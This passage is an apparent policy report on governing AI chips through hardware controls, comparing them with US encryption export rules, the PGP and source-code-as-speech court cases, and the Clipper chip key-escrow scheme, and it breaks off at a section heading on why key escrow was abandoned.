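# Backlash and Evasion in Technology Controls: Lessons from Encryption, Mining and Drones for Governing AI Chips

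## What are hardware controls on AI, and why compare them with older technologies?

Hardware controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that governments enforce through the chips on which AI runs. A government can limit who buys the chips, record who owns them, check where they are or restrict what they can do. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render graphics and researchers began using in earnest to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012. In this report, "AI chip" usually means a data-centre GPU fast enough to train or run large AI models. Compute is the processing power that AI chips supply, and compute governance means using rules on these chips to steer AI development.

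These controls have a short record. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and proposals to track chips after sale are newer still. Governments have a much longer record of controlling other technologies that ordinary people also own, such as encryption software and drones. Some of those rules collapsed under protest, lawsuits and evasion, and some survived. Comparing these cases can inform the design of AI chip controls by showing which kinds hobbyists and researchers accept and which are hard to evade.

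### Why chips are a point of control

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of these to govern, partly because it is hard to hide. A large AI cluster holds tens of thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

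Chips also differ from the other inputs because one person's use excludes another's. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do a second at the same time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model almost for free. Chips are also easy to measure. An inspector can count them, and a law can set a threshold, such as a number of operations per second, above which it applies.

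The AI chip supply chain runs through very few companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to estimates from 2021 to 2023. These figures are old, and the shares could change. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which this concentration makes controls practical is already shrinking, while the more ambitious devices would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

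Governments cannot fully control AI by controlling compute. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, developers may learn to spread training across many sites, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Sastry and colleagues still advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing, such as a student's use of a gaming card, because doing so would threaten privacy.

### Where a control can act

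A rule can take hold at several stages in a chip's life, and the choice of stage largely settles who feels it.

| Control point | What the rule does | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Limits who can make the chip | US-led limits on exports of chipmaking machines |
| Sale | Limits who can buy it | US limits on chip exports to China |
| Ownership | Records who has it | An international chip registry (proposed) |
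| Location | Checks where it is | The Chip Security Act (pending in the US Congress) |
| Function | Restricts what it can do | Caps on the speed of links between chips (proposed) |
| Use | Restricts or reports what people do with it | A 2023 US order on reporting large training runs, which the next administration revoked |

Most chip owners never notice controls on manufacture, which apply to a handful of companies, but controls on function or use affect machines that people have already paid for.

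Ansari points out that export rules depend on being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect its passage through third countries and stop a barred buyer from renting the same computing power over the internet. The rules themselves provide no way to do any of this. Location verification, meaning any method of checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is, would close part of this gap. The Chip Security Act would require it through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act is one of three chip bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill, and on December 3, 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's chair endorsed a set of chip measures, as reported in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for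 Defense Bill* (2026).

Some controls are much closer to ready than others. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that cloud companies could hand over billing records today, while a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations still needs research.

### When evasion pays

People who dislike a control can fight it or get round it. Backlash is organised or widespread resistance through protest, boycott, lawsuits, lobbying or open defiance. Evasion means getting the controlled capability despite the rule. It can be illegal, as with smuggling, or legal, as when a company moves abroad or redesigns its product to fall just under a threshold. Diversion occurs when a legally sold item is passed to a forbidden user or country, and displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves elsewhere instead of stopping.

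The standard account of when rule-breaking pays is economic. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, F the punishment expressed in money and U the value the offender puts on any sum. The expected utility of the offence is then

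p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, U is just the money itself and the expression shrinks to Y − pF. Now split Y into the benefit of evasion, B, minus the cost of carrying it out, C, and count B as the gain over staying legal. Evasion pays when

B > C + p × F.

As an invented example of how the terms trade off, suppose a broker can make $1,000,000 by diverting a batch of chips to a barred buyer. Shell companies and false paperwork cost $200,000. The chance of getting caught is 5%, and the penalty is $4,000,000, including the seized goods. The right-hand side is $200,000 plus 5% of $4,000,000, or $400,000, so the broker expects to clear $600,000. A government could eliminate that profit by raising the chance of detection above 20% or the penalty above $16,000,000. It could also make evasion cost more than $800,000, for instance with a location check that takes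 a lot of work to fool, or cut the benefit below $400,000, perhaps by allowing legal sales of a chip that is nearly as good.

Heavier penalties look like the weakest of these in practice, although all of them are interchangeable on paper. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of deterrence research, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) found that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most, its speed next and its severity least. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that held for the broker, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 25% would remove the profit but might still not stop the shipments. The estimate comes from criminology, though, and a trading firm that calculates its expected profit may respond to smaller risks. Tyler's review does find that deterrence works better for economically motivated offences, such as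 burglary, than for impulsive ones, and chip smuggling is plainly economically motivated.

The same condition is much less favorable to a control on a mass-market device. Suppose the owner of a home computer would pay $50 to be rid of a lock on it, a free download removes the lock, and one in a thousand owners who remove it is fined $10,000. The expected penalty is $10, so every owner who values removal at $50 gains by evading the control. No agency can watch millions of homes closely enough to change that.

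### Why people obey anyway

Yet people obey many rules that they could profit from breaking. Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* gives a mainly ethical explanation. Tyler's 1990 study compared three influences on everyday compliance with the law. The strongest was whether people thought the law was morally right, followed by whether they thought the authorities were entitled to obedience, and then the risk of punishment. The second influence is called legitimacy, which means that the people bound by a rule accept it as justified and fairly made, and so comply without force.

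Much of legitimacy depends on procedure. Tyler interviewed people in a Chicago traffic court where judges routinely dismissed the cases of drivers who turned up. The drivers left with no fine and no record, but they were angry because they had wanted a hearing. Across many such studies, people want a chance to give their side, neutral and consistent decisions, respectful treatment, and honest authorities who consider their needs. When a law conflicts with the public's view of right and wrong, as American Prohibition did with alcohol, it is harder to enforce whatever the penalties.

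Legitimacy also helps enforcers, because when fewer people break a rule, each violator is more likely to be pursued. In another invented case, an agency regulates 100,000 owners and can pursue 500 violators a year. If 20,000 owners evade the rule, each runs a 2.5% risk of being pursued. If owners think the rule is fair and only 1,000 evade it, the risk rises to 50%, well past Tyler's threshold. These figures assume that investigators can tell violators from everyone else. That is easier when the public helps, and Tyler finds that people who see authorities as legitimate are more willing to report offences.

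This evidence mostly concerns people dealing with their own police, courts and employers. For chips, it plausibly extends to a university laboratory or a domestic cloud company facing a national regulator. It is much less likely to extend to a smuggling network or a foreign military buyer, which has no particular reason to care whether a US rule was fairly made. Controls on those groups have to rely on making evasion difficult or expensive and on the chance of detection. There is also evidence that a regime built on sanctions weakens people's own reasons to comply. But Tyler cites a policing experiment in which officers saturated high-crime areas after training in fair treatment, and crime fell while the legitimacy of the police rose. Strict enforcement therefore need not reduce public support for an authority.

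### The older cases

Five sets of cases supply the comparison.

- The United States long treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, until software such as PGP and a series of court cases helped to wear the policy down.
- In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while official agencies held copies of the keys, an arrangement known as key escrow.
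- Manufacturers have sold consumer devices, from DVD players to graphics cards, with some functions deliberately locked or slowed.
- Several governments, most prominently China's in 2021, have banned cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital currency by performing huge numbers of calculations.
- Since 2015 the United States has required owners of all but the lightest drones to register.

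Encryption is the example people most often cite against AI controls, and one of four technologies that the research organisation RAND examined. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering by the risks they posed, whether they were dual-use (having both civilian and military or harmful applications), how hard it was to enter the field, and whether they involved physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology posed grave risks, was hard to enter, and used materials that inspectors could monitor. The internet also had physical infrastructure, but it posed few safety risks at the start. Genetic engineering was risky and fairly easy to enter, but researchers worked with physical materials such as cell cultures. Only encryption had no controllable physical assets. It ran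 on computers, but governments wanted to contain the knowledge and code.

Vermeer calls encryption a cautionary tale. Export rules probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but motivated users, who may have been the ones security agencies worried about most, got it anyway. Vermeer partly blames the failure on a loss of consensus. Around 1979, officials and academics had agreed on limited reviews of research, but that agreement weakened as commercial demand grew and companies felt shut out of decisions.

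For AI, Vermeer's answer depends largely on whether specialised chips remain necessary. If dangerous systems require scarce resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, governments can learn from nuclear governance. If people can build such systems on general-purpose computers, hardware controls may not work at all, and aggressive attempts to impose them could repeat the experience with encryption.

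### Two limits of the comparison

Chips can't be sent over the internet as encryption software can, so the failure of encryption controls is fairly weak evidence about whether a government can restrict chip sales or locate chips. It is more relevant to controls on what a chip can do. A lock inside a chip usually depends on code, and once one person works out how to remove it, the method may spread as easily as an encryption program did. Trained models are also files, so a rule that keeps chips out of a country does not keep out models trained elsewhere.

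The other limit is selection bias. Encryption export rules and the Clipper chip are famous because people fought them, and a list of famous fights will make controls on technology look more hopeless than they are. Vermeer's cases include a counterexample from the 1970s, when leading biologists called for a pause in certain gene-splicing experiments and laboratories everywhere observed it without a revolt. The historical cases can show how a particular design came to fail or survive, but not how often controls fail. Vermeer quotes a warning that also applies to the controls that survived: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

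## Did export rules stop strong encryption from spreading?

US export rules did not stop people abroad from getting strong encryption if they looked for it, but the rules probably kept it out of many ordinary products for much of the 1990s, including products sold in the United States. Whether the rules failed depends on whom the government was trying to stop.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message with an algorithm, which may be public, and a key, which works like a password. Until late 1996 the State Department controlled exports of encryption under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on selling weapons abroad. Those rules covered tanks, body armour and radar, as well as software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v.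 US Dept. of State* (1996). Officials told the court that the spread of such products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information from the United States.

The State Department did allow some exports. In practice a company could get fast approval for a mass-market program if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has

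2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776

possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Strong products used 128-bit keys, which have

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

possible values, or 2^88 times as many (about 3 × 10^26).

A machine that tests a billion keys per second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, and on average it finds the right one in about nine minutes. The same machine would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key, and a billion such machines would still need about ten trillion years. 40-bit keys also gave users less protection every year, because computers kept getting faster while the limit stayed the same.

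In public-key systems such as RSA, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only its owner can decrypt. These systems need much longer keys because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possible key. Exported products could use 512-bit RSA, which officials thought was strong enough for everyday use but the US government could break, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

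No law stopped Americans from selling strong encryption to each other, but Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the export rules as de facto domestic controls. Manufacturers could sell a strong version at home but only a weak one abroad, and they often produced only the weak one for both markets. That presumably saved them the cost of maintaining two products and the risk of the strong one being exported.

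### PGP gets out

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a software developer with no overseas sales to protect, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting messages, and gave it away. Jarvis and Martin report that he sped up the work because of a proposed bill. Joe Biden, then a senator, had added language to it expressing the view that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages.

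In June 1991 someone posted PGP to Usenet, a worldwide system of online discussion groups, and it spread quickly around the globe. Zimmermann consistently denied putting it on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

US Customs opened a formal investigation into PGP's export in 1993, two months before the government announced its plan for key escrow. Jarvis and Martin think officials may have encouraged the investigation to remove an obstacle to that plan, although they can't show it. No US law barred distributing encryption software within the country, but if prosecutors could establish that putting a program online counted as exporting it, they could restrict domestic publication as well.

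The investigation of Zimmermann ended in January 1996. His lawyer, Dubois, published a letter in *News Release* in which the prosecutor said only that the government would not prosecute Zimmermann over the Usenet posting. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel told AP (1996) that officials wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but still wanted everyone to be scared. No court ever ruled on whether Zimmermann had exported anything.

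Becker's condition, that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they risk losing, explains much of the difference between PGP and commercial software. A foreign user could download PGP for free with almost no risk of punishment, so even a slight desire for privacy was reason enough to do it. A US software company that exported a strong version without a licence would very probably be caught, because it had a known address and officials could inspect its catalogue and products, and it could lose its business.

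### Code on paper and code on disk

Opponents of the rules enjoyed pointing out that officials treated encryption code as a munition on a diskette but not in a printed book. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, its human-readable program text, as a book. A reader anywhere could scan the pages and have working code within hours, according to phreak.fm (2026). That estimate is probably optimistic for such a long program, because someone would have to correct scanning errors, but it was certainly possible to recover the code this way. Protesters also wore T-shirts printed with a three-line encryption program by the British cryptographer Adam Back.

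Phil Karn, a network engineer, went to court over the different treatment of printed and electronic code. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several strong ciphers. The department said it did not. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and the department classified the diskette as a defence article. By then the book had sold around 15,000 copies, over 1,500 of them overseas, as Jarvis and Martin note.

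After two failed appeals within the department, Karn sued, arguing that the decision was arbitrary and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Charles Richey rejected the whole case in March 1996. He dismissed the claim that the classification was arbitrary because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the President put on the munitions list. He assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected source code, but found that the government was restricting the code for what it did, not for the ideas it expressed. Such a rule is lawful if it serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than it needs to.

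Karn objected that the code was already available abroad. Judge Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to examine it. He also found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. It does, but only for the first person to type the code in, because everyone after that can copy the file.

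### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein got much further with a similar complaint. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he noticed that the government freely allowed the export of one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program of under four printed pages that could turn such a function into an encryption system, partly to show that the government's distinction between hash functions and encryption made no sense. Then he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals ruling, the department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the program, his plain-English instructions and even his academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper in June 1995, after Bernstein had sued.

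In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that source code was speech. In December she held that ITAR's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak.

The government had changed the rules just before that decision. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which licenses dual-use goods. Encryption was no longer classed as a munition, but researchers gained very little. Under the new rules, posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export. Other software was exempt if it was already public, came from basic research or was available from foreign suppliers, but encryption software got none of these exemptions. Code on disk still needed a licence and printed code did not,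 although officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Violators risked fines of up to $250,000 and ten years in prison. Patel called the new rules "even less friendly to speech than the ITAR" and struck them down too in August 1997, but her order was on hold while the government appealed.

The Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also controls a computer directly. The judges rejected the idea that any such function removes the protection for speech, noting that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too.

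Most of the opinion was about procedure. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and set no more specific standard. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court. The majority ruled only on source code and took no position on object code, the form a machine runs. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security.

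The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. He sued in August 1996. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department for a ruling, and it found that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but the electronic version would need a licence if it contained any of the controlled software. Junger lost in July 1998. The district judge considered encryption software "especially functional rather than expressive", as quoted by Internet Library.

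In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed that judgment in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. The court did not decide whether it did in this case, and sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed again.

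### How the rules and the lawsuits ended

The Commerce Department's new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. They exempted publicly available source code from licensing, although publishers still had to notify the government. They also let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

Karn lost in court, and the Commerce Department refused a second request in 1997. After the reform, he let a court dismiss his case as moot. He concluded in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn, 2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". Junger settled rather than risk the appeal ruling, according to his statement reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

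Bernstein's case took longer. The Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the appeal, but the rehearing never took place. The court returned the case to Patel in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein then challenged the new rules as still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, for instance against researchers who revised an algorithm together at a conference. Patel relied on those promises and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) said he would be back if officials changed their minds and started harassing researchers.

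The only appeals court to rule against the encryption rules withdrew its opinion, so the popular account that the courts struck them down is too simple. *Peter Junger, Digital Freedom Fighter* (Cohn and Tien, 2007) describes *Junger* as the highest-level surviving precedent for treating computer programs as protected speech, and that ruling allows for national security exceptions. A blog post from the time, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accuses the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. If so, the lawsuits still worked by putting pressure on officials. The government kept its power to license encryption, although researchers won the freedom to publish.

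### Did the controls fail?

Export rules did not stop anyone willing to make a small effort from getting strong encryption. PGP spread abroad soon after its release, and Karn could point to foreign websites that had carried the code from his diskette for years. Criminals and foreign intelligence services, which officials named as their main worry, could get strong encryption as easily as anyone else.

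However, most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, and the controls did better at limiting that. Richey observed that without them, foreign targets would have more encryption products to choose from, which is hard to dispute. Weise (1996), in *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program*, described PGP as widely used, but according to Tech Insider's *Zimmermann trying to retrieve rights to PGP from ViaCrypt*, five years after its release it was a brand name among privacy activists and hackers, with a small following in business. Meanwhile, companies were shipping weak encryption to far more people.

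Nobody has shown how long the delay was or how much intelligence it gained for the United States. The best evidence would be the record of what US agencies were able to read, which is secret. Export rules also can't be the only reason private email stayed unencrypted, because PGP was legal inside the United States the whole time and most Americans never used it.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, gives another reason in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), arguing that the legacy of the reform was "to trade privacy for encryption", although it is usually described as a victory for privacy. Companies quickly adopted encryption for online payments, which required it, but they had much less reason to stop themselves from reading users' messages. In 1997 the Clinton administration had endorsed advertising as the way to fund internet commerce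 and put no limits on companies' surveillance of their users. Large email providers left PGP-style encryption out of their standard services, and the government could ask those providers for the data they collected.

Whittaker suspects that security agencies accepted the reform because they expected to get data this way, but admits having no hard proof. Whatever the agencies' motive, removing the export rules let companies offer strong encryption and left them to decide who got it. The delay in protecting ordinary messages was therefore partly due to companies' commercial decisions, and the controls were less responsible for it than the dates alone suggest.

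### The weakness that outlived the law

Export-grade ciphers stayed in web software long after the law stopped requiring them. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that could let an attacker on the network downgrade a secure web connection to one of these ciphers if both the browser and the website were vulnerable. Scans found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust still accepted export-grade encryption, as did 26.3% of all secure web servers and 9.6% of those at the million most popular domains. According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack*, the share among servers with trusted certificates later fell to 6.5%, but the share at the most popular domains fell only to 8.5%.

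Later that year another team disclosed Logjam, a related flaw in a different method of agreeing on keys. The team showed it could downgrade connections to 80% of the servers that still supported the export version of that method. Those servers were a much smaller group than all web servers, so the figure does not mean that Logjam was worse than FREAK.

These figures measure exposure, not break-ins. Server operators and software makers share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old ciphers. Still, the ciphers existed only because of the export rules, and they put Americans at risk along with everyone else. A government that requires a deliberate weakness for foreigners has to expect that its own citizens will end up with it too, and that it will outlast the policy.

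### What carries over to a physical good

Once one person had posted PGP, it spread by copying, whereas smugglers have to get every AI chip across the border. Vermeer finds that controls on information and other non-physical assets are often necessary but not sufficient, and that effective regimes mostly focus on things inspectors can monitor.

The free-speech argument also depends mostly on software. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the encryption rules with a law requiring building permits, which poses little danger of censorship even if an official could abuse it against a newspaper. A licence to ship a chip looks much more like a building permit than permission to publish. Richey also cited an appeal by a defendant convicted of exporting laser mirrors without a licence. The court refused even to review whether the mirrors were on the control list, and courts would probably defer to the government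 in a similar way on chip exports. The exception would be a rule against publishing code, such as a program that removes a restriction built into a chip. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the program's source code would be protected speech, and the government would have to show that its security interest outweighed that protection.

Other lessons would hold for a physical product. A chipmaker facing a restriction in one market has to choose, as software companies did, between making two versions and giving everyone the restricted one. A weakness built in for enforcement could last even longer in hardware, because owners can update software but often can't fix a flaw in the silicon.

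The way officials ran the licensing system also did damage unrelated to copying. They gave researchers vague standards, open-ended delays and no appeal to a court, and a chip licensing office run the same way could face similar lawsuits. Companies might complain less openly than researchers. The Ninth Circuit quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which vendors said they had good reason to keep quiet about their dissatisfaction, because they were at the mercy of the people who granted their licences. A chip company that needs export licences is in the same position, so its silence about a rule is weak evidence that it accepts the rule.

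## Why did the Clipper chip fail?

The Clipper chip failed because almost nobody outside the US government wanted to buy it. Key escrow, the policy behind the chip, lasted about three years longer. Officials most likely dropped the policy because technology companies persuaded them that it would make American firms lose their foreign customers. The two failures are worth considering separately because the evidence about each is different.

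### What the government proposed

In 1992 AT&T announced a small box that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone else who owned one. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher with 56-bit keys. According to Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, officials worried that criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps (*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and designs American ones, hurriedly drew up an alternative. Officials persuaded AT&T to switch to it and agreed to buy a large number of the new boxes, and AT&T recalled the old ones.

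The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the scheme on April 16 as a "voluntary program" with industry. The Clipper chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. These were 24 bits longer than the keys of DES, so Skipjack had 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many possible keys. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that a panel of outside experts estimated it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to the 1993 cost of trying every DES key. That matches computing costs halving every 18 months, since 24 halvings × 1.5 years = 36 years.

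In exchange for this protection, the government kept a copy of each chip's unique key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, held one half, and a division of the Treasury held the other. Each half was an 80-bit number, as long as the key itself, and a computer combined them by writing 1 wherever their bits differed and 0 wherever they matched. For example, the four-bit numbers 0110 and 1101 combine to give 1011. A thief who steals only 0110 learns nothing about the key, which could still be any of the 16 possible values.

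### One call, from encryption to decryption

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes how the system would work when a call was tapped. Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the cipher and publicly supported the plan.

1. The two callers press a button on their boxes. The boxes exchange some public values over the line, and each computes the same secret session key for the call.
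2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own unique key. It adds its serial number and a check value, then encrypts the whole package with a "family key" that all the chips share.
3. The chips send each other these packages and check them. If the checks succeed, they use the session key to encrypt the conversation in both directions.
4. A police agent with legal authority to tap the line runs the encrypted call through a special decryption machine. The machine opens the outer layer of the package and reads the serial number. The agent now knows which chip is in use but still can't understand the call.
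5. The agent sends the serial number to both escrow agencies and certifies that the wiretap is lawful. A government attorney on the case has to confirm it.
6. Officers from both agencies bring their halves to the machine on floppy disks. The machine combines them into the chip's unique key, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.
7. The agent erases the unique key by the time the authorisation runs out and sends both agencies confirmation.

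The designers wanted an automated version to finish within two hours of the agent's request. When Denning and Smid published their account in September 1994, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

The safeguards against a single corrupt official were fairly strong, but the limits on how long access lasted were weaker. A chip's unique key never changed, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every call the chip had ever made or would make. When an industry group pointed this out, officials answered that procedures would control how the keys were used and that later chips could include technical limits.

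### The government's case

Officials had a reasonable concern, and Clipper addressed it better than the weak encryption that the export rules encouraged. Clipper would have given users strong protection against everyone except an agency with both halves of the key. The White House promised access only "when lawfully authorized", and Attorney General Janet Reno published procedures for releasing keys under wiretap orders, as the privacy group EPIC records in its timeline.

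NIST gave the fullest defence of the technology when it adopted it as a federal standard in February 1994. In *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST said that neither federal agencies nor the public had to use the chip and that the administration would not propose new laws limiting encryption. It said the cipher was secret because, if the NSA published it, anyone could build a product with the government's strong cipher but no escrow. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to establish and $16 million a year to run.

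Anyone who knew what the FBI wanted would have found it hard to believe the promise that Clipper would stay voluntary. Jarvis and Martin quote a classified 1992 FBI report that argued for prohibiting encryption that police could not decrypt in real time. A voluntary chip also had an obvious flaw as a police tool, because criminals could buy something else. In Becker's terms, evasion cost almost nothing and carried no penalty. NIST replied that the government hoped to make escrowed devices so common and affordable that people would use them by default. That could have caught careless criminals, who are probably the majority, but only if ordinary customers bought the chip first.

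The harm that officials warned of was slow to appear. Blaze notes that US police encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps reported for 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. These figures exclude wiretaps that police didn't request because they expected encryption to defeat them. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency was right in the long run, and that society is only beginning to feel the effects of unbreakable encryption in mass-market products.

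### Who objected, and how many bought it

NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Kehl and colleagues count two of the 320 as positive. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, which show how well it could organise its supporters, not what the public thought. The reasons people gave are more informative than the count.

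| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system were missing | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| A standard was premature before wider policy decisions | 8 | 181 |
| US companies would lose competitiveness abroad | 8 | 28 |
| Other encryption might be banned next | 5 | 200 |
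| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

In 1993, more industry groups complained about secrecy than about foreign sales. NIST answered the objections one by one but changed only technical details, and it ruled most of the complaints about escrow procedures outside the scope of the standard. In a separate NIST statement, officials attributed many of the hostile comments to "misunderstanding or skepticism" about the chip's voluntary status. People who had asked for a hearing on the policy had good reason to feel they had not received one, and Tyler's research would predict that a government loses legitimacy this way.

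Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) organised an email petition against the Clipper chip and reported more than 47,000 signatures in *"Clipper" Petition Delivered to White House*. Kehl and colleagues put the figure at over 50,000, which was unprecedented for an internet campaign at the time. They also cite a CNN/Time poll from March 1994 in which 80% of Americans opposed the chip. The wording may have strongly influenced that result, since most people had probably never thought about key escrow before a pollster described it to them. In a January 1994 letter to President Clinton, published by CPSR (1994), more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy experts complained that agencies concerned with surveillance had developed the plan in secret.

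Industry was almost as hostile. In 1993, 26 large computer companies questioned the plan's economic viability in a joint statement. One of them, AT&T, was the only company ever to sell a full product with the chip in it.

Officials had expected government orders to create a market for the chip. In a February 1994 newsletter, the campaign group CPSR (1994) estimated that the government had ordered about 10,000 chips and that purchases that year would reach 70,000. Private demand never came close to justifying those estimates. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer for AT&T's telephone security device, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

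Politics aside, the box was a poor purchase. It cost over $1,000, and a reviewer in *Big Brother Calling* praised the engineering but noted that a buyer needed a pair. The pair cost more than $2,000 and secured calls between two telephones, but didn't protect calls to anyone else. The first buyers of any secure telephone have this problem, so escrow doesn't fully explain the weak sales, though it gave customers another reason to wait for something cheaper.

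### Blaze's finding

In 1994 Blaze found that a user could defeat the chip's escrow feature and still use its encryption. *The New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that the finding did not weaken anyone's privacy, and that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose easier methods, such as a device without escrow. It added that government researchers had known about the possibility and accepted it. This was a fair technical defense of the engineers' work, but it did not justify the policy, because it conceded that the chip could only catch people who made no effort to avoid it.

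Kehl and colleagues call the discovery the "final death blow" for Clipper. They argue that officials who could be locked out of their own surveillance system did not look qualified to dictate technical standards to everyone else. The timing is consistent with their account. Within two months the EFF was circulating a notice headed "White House retreats on Clipper", which Weaver (1994) forwarded to a programmers' mailing list in *Clipper news*. By January 1995 an analyst in *The Wall Street Journal* was calling the chip dead.

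Blaze is more modest about the paper's effect. He thinks it may have hastened the end, but that key escrow would have failed even with a sound mechanism, because the database of keys would have been a tempting target and software was making encryption almost free just as the government asked people to buy special hardware for it. That seems right, since few people had wanted the device before the flaw became public.

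### Why officials gave up on key escrow

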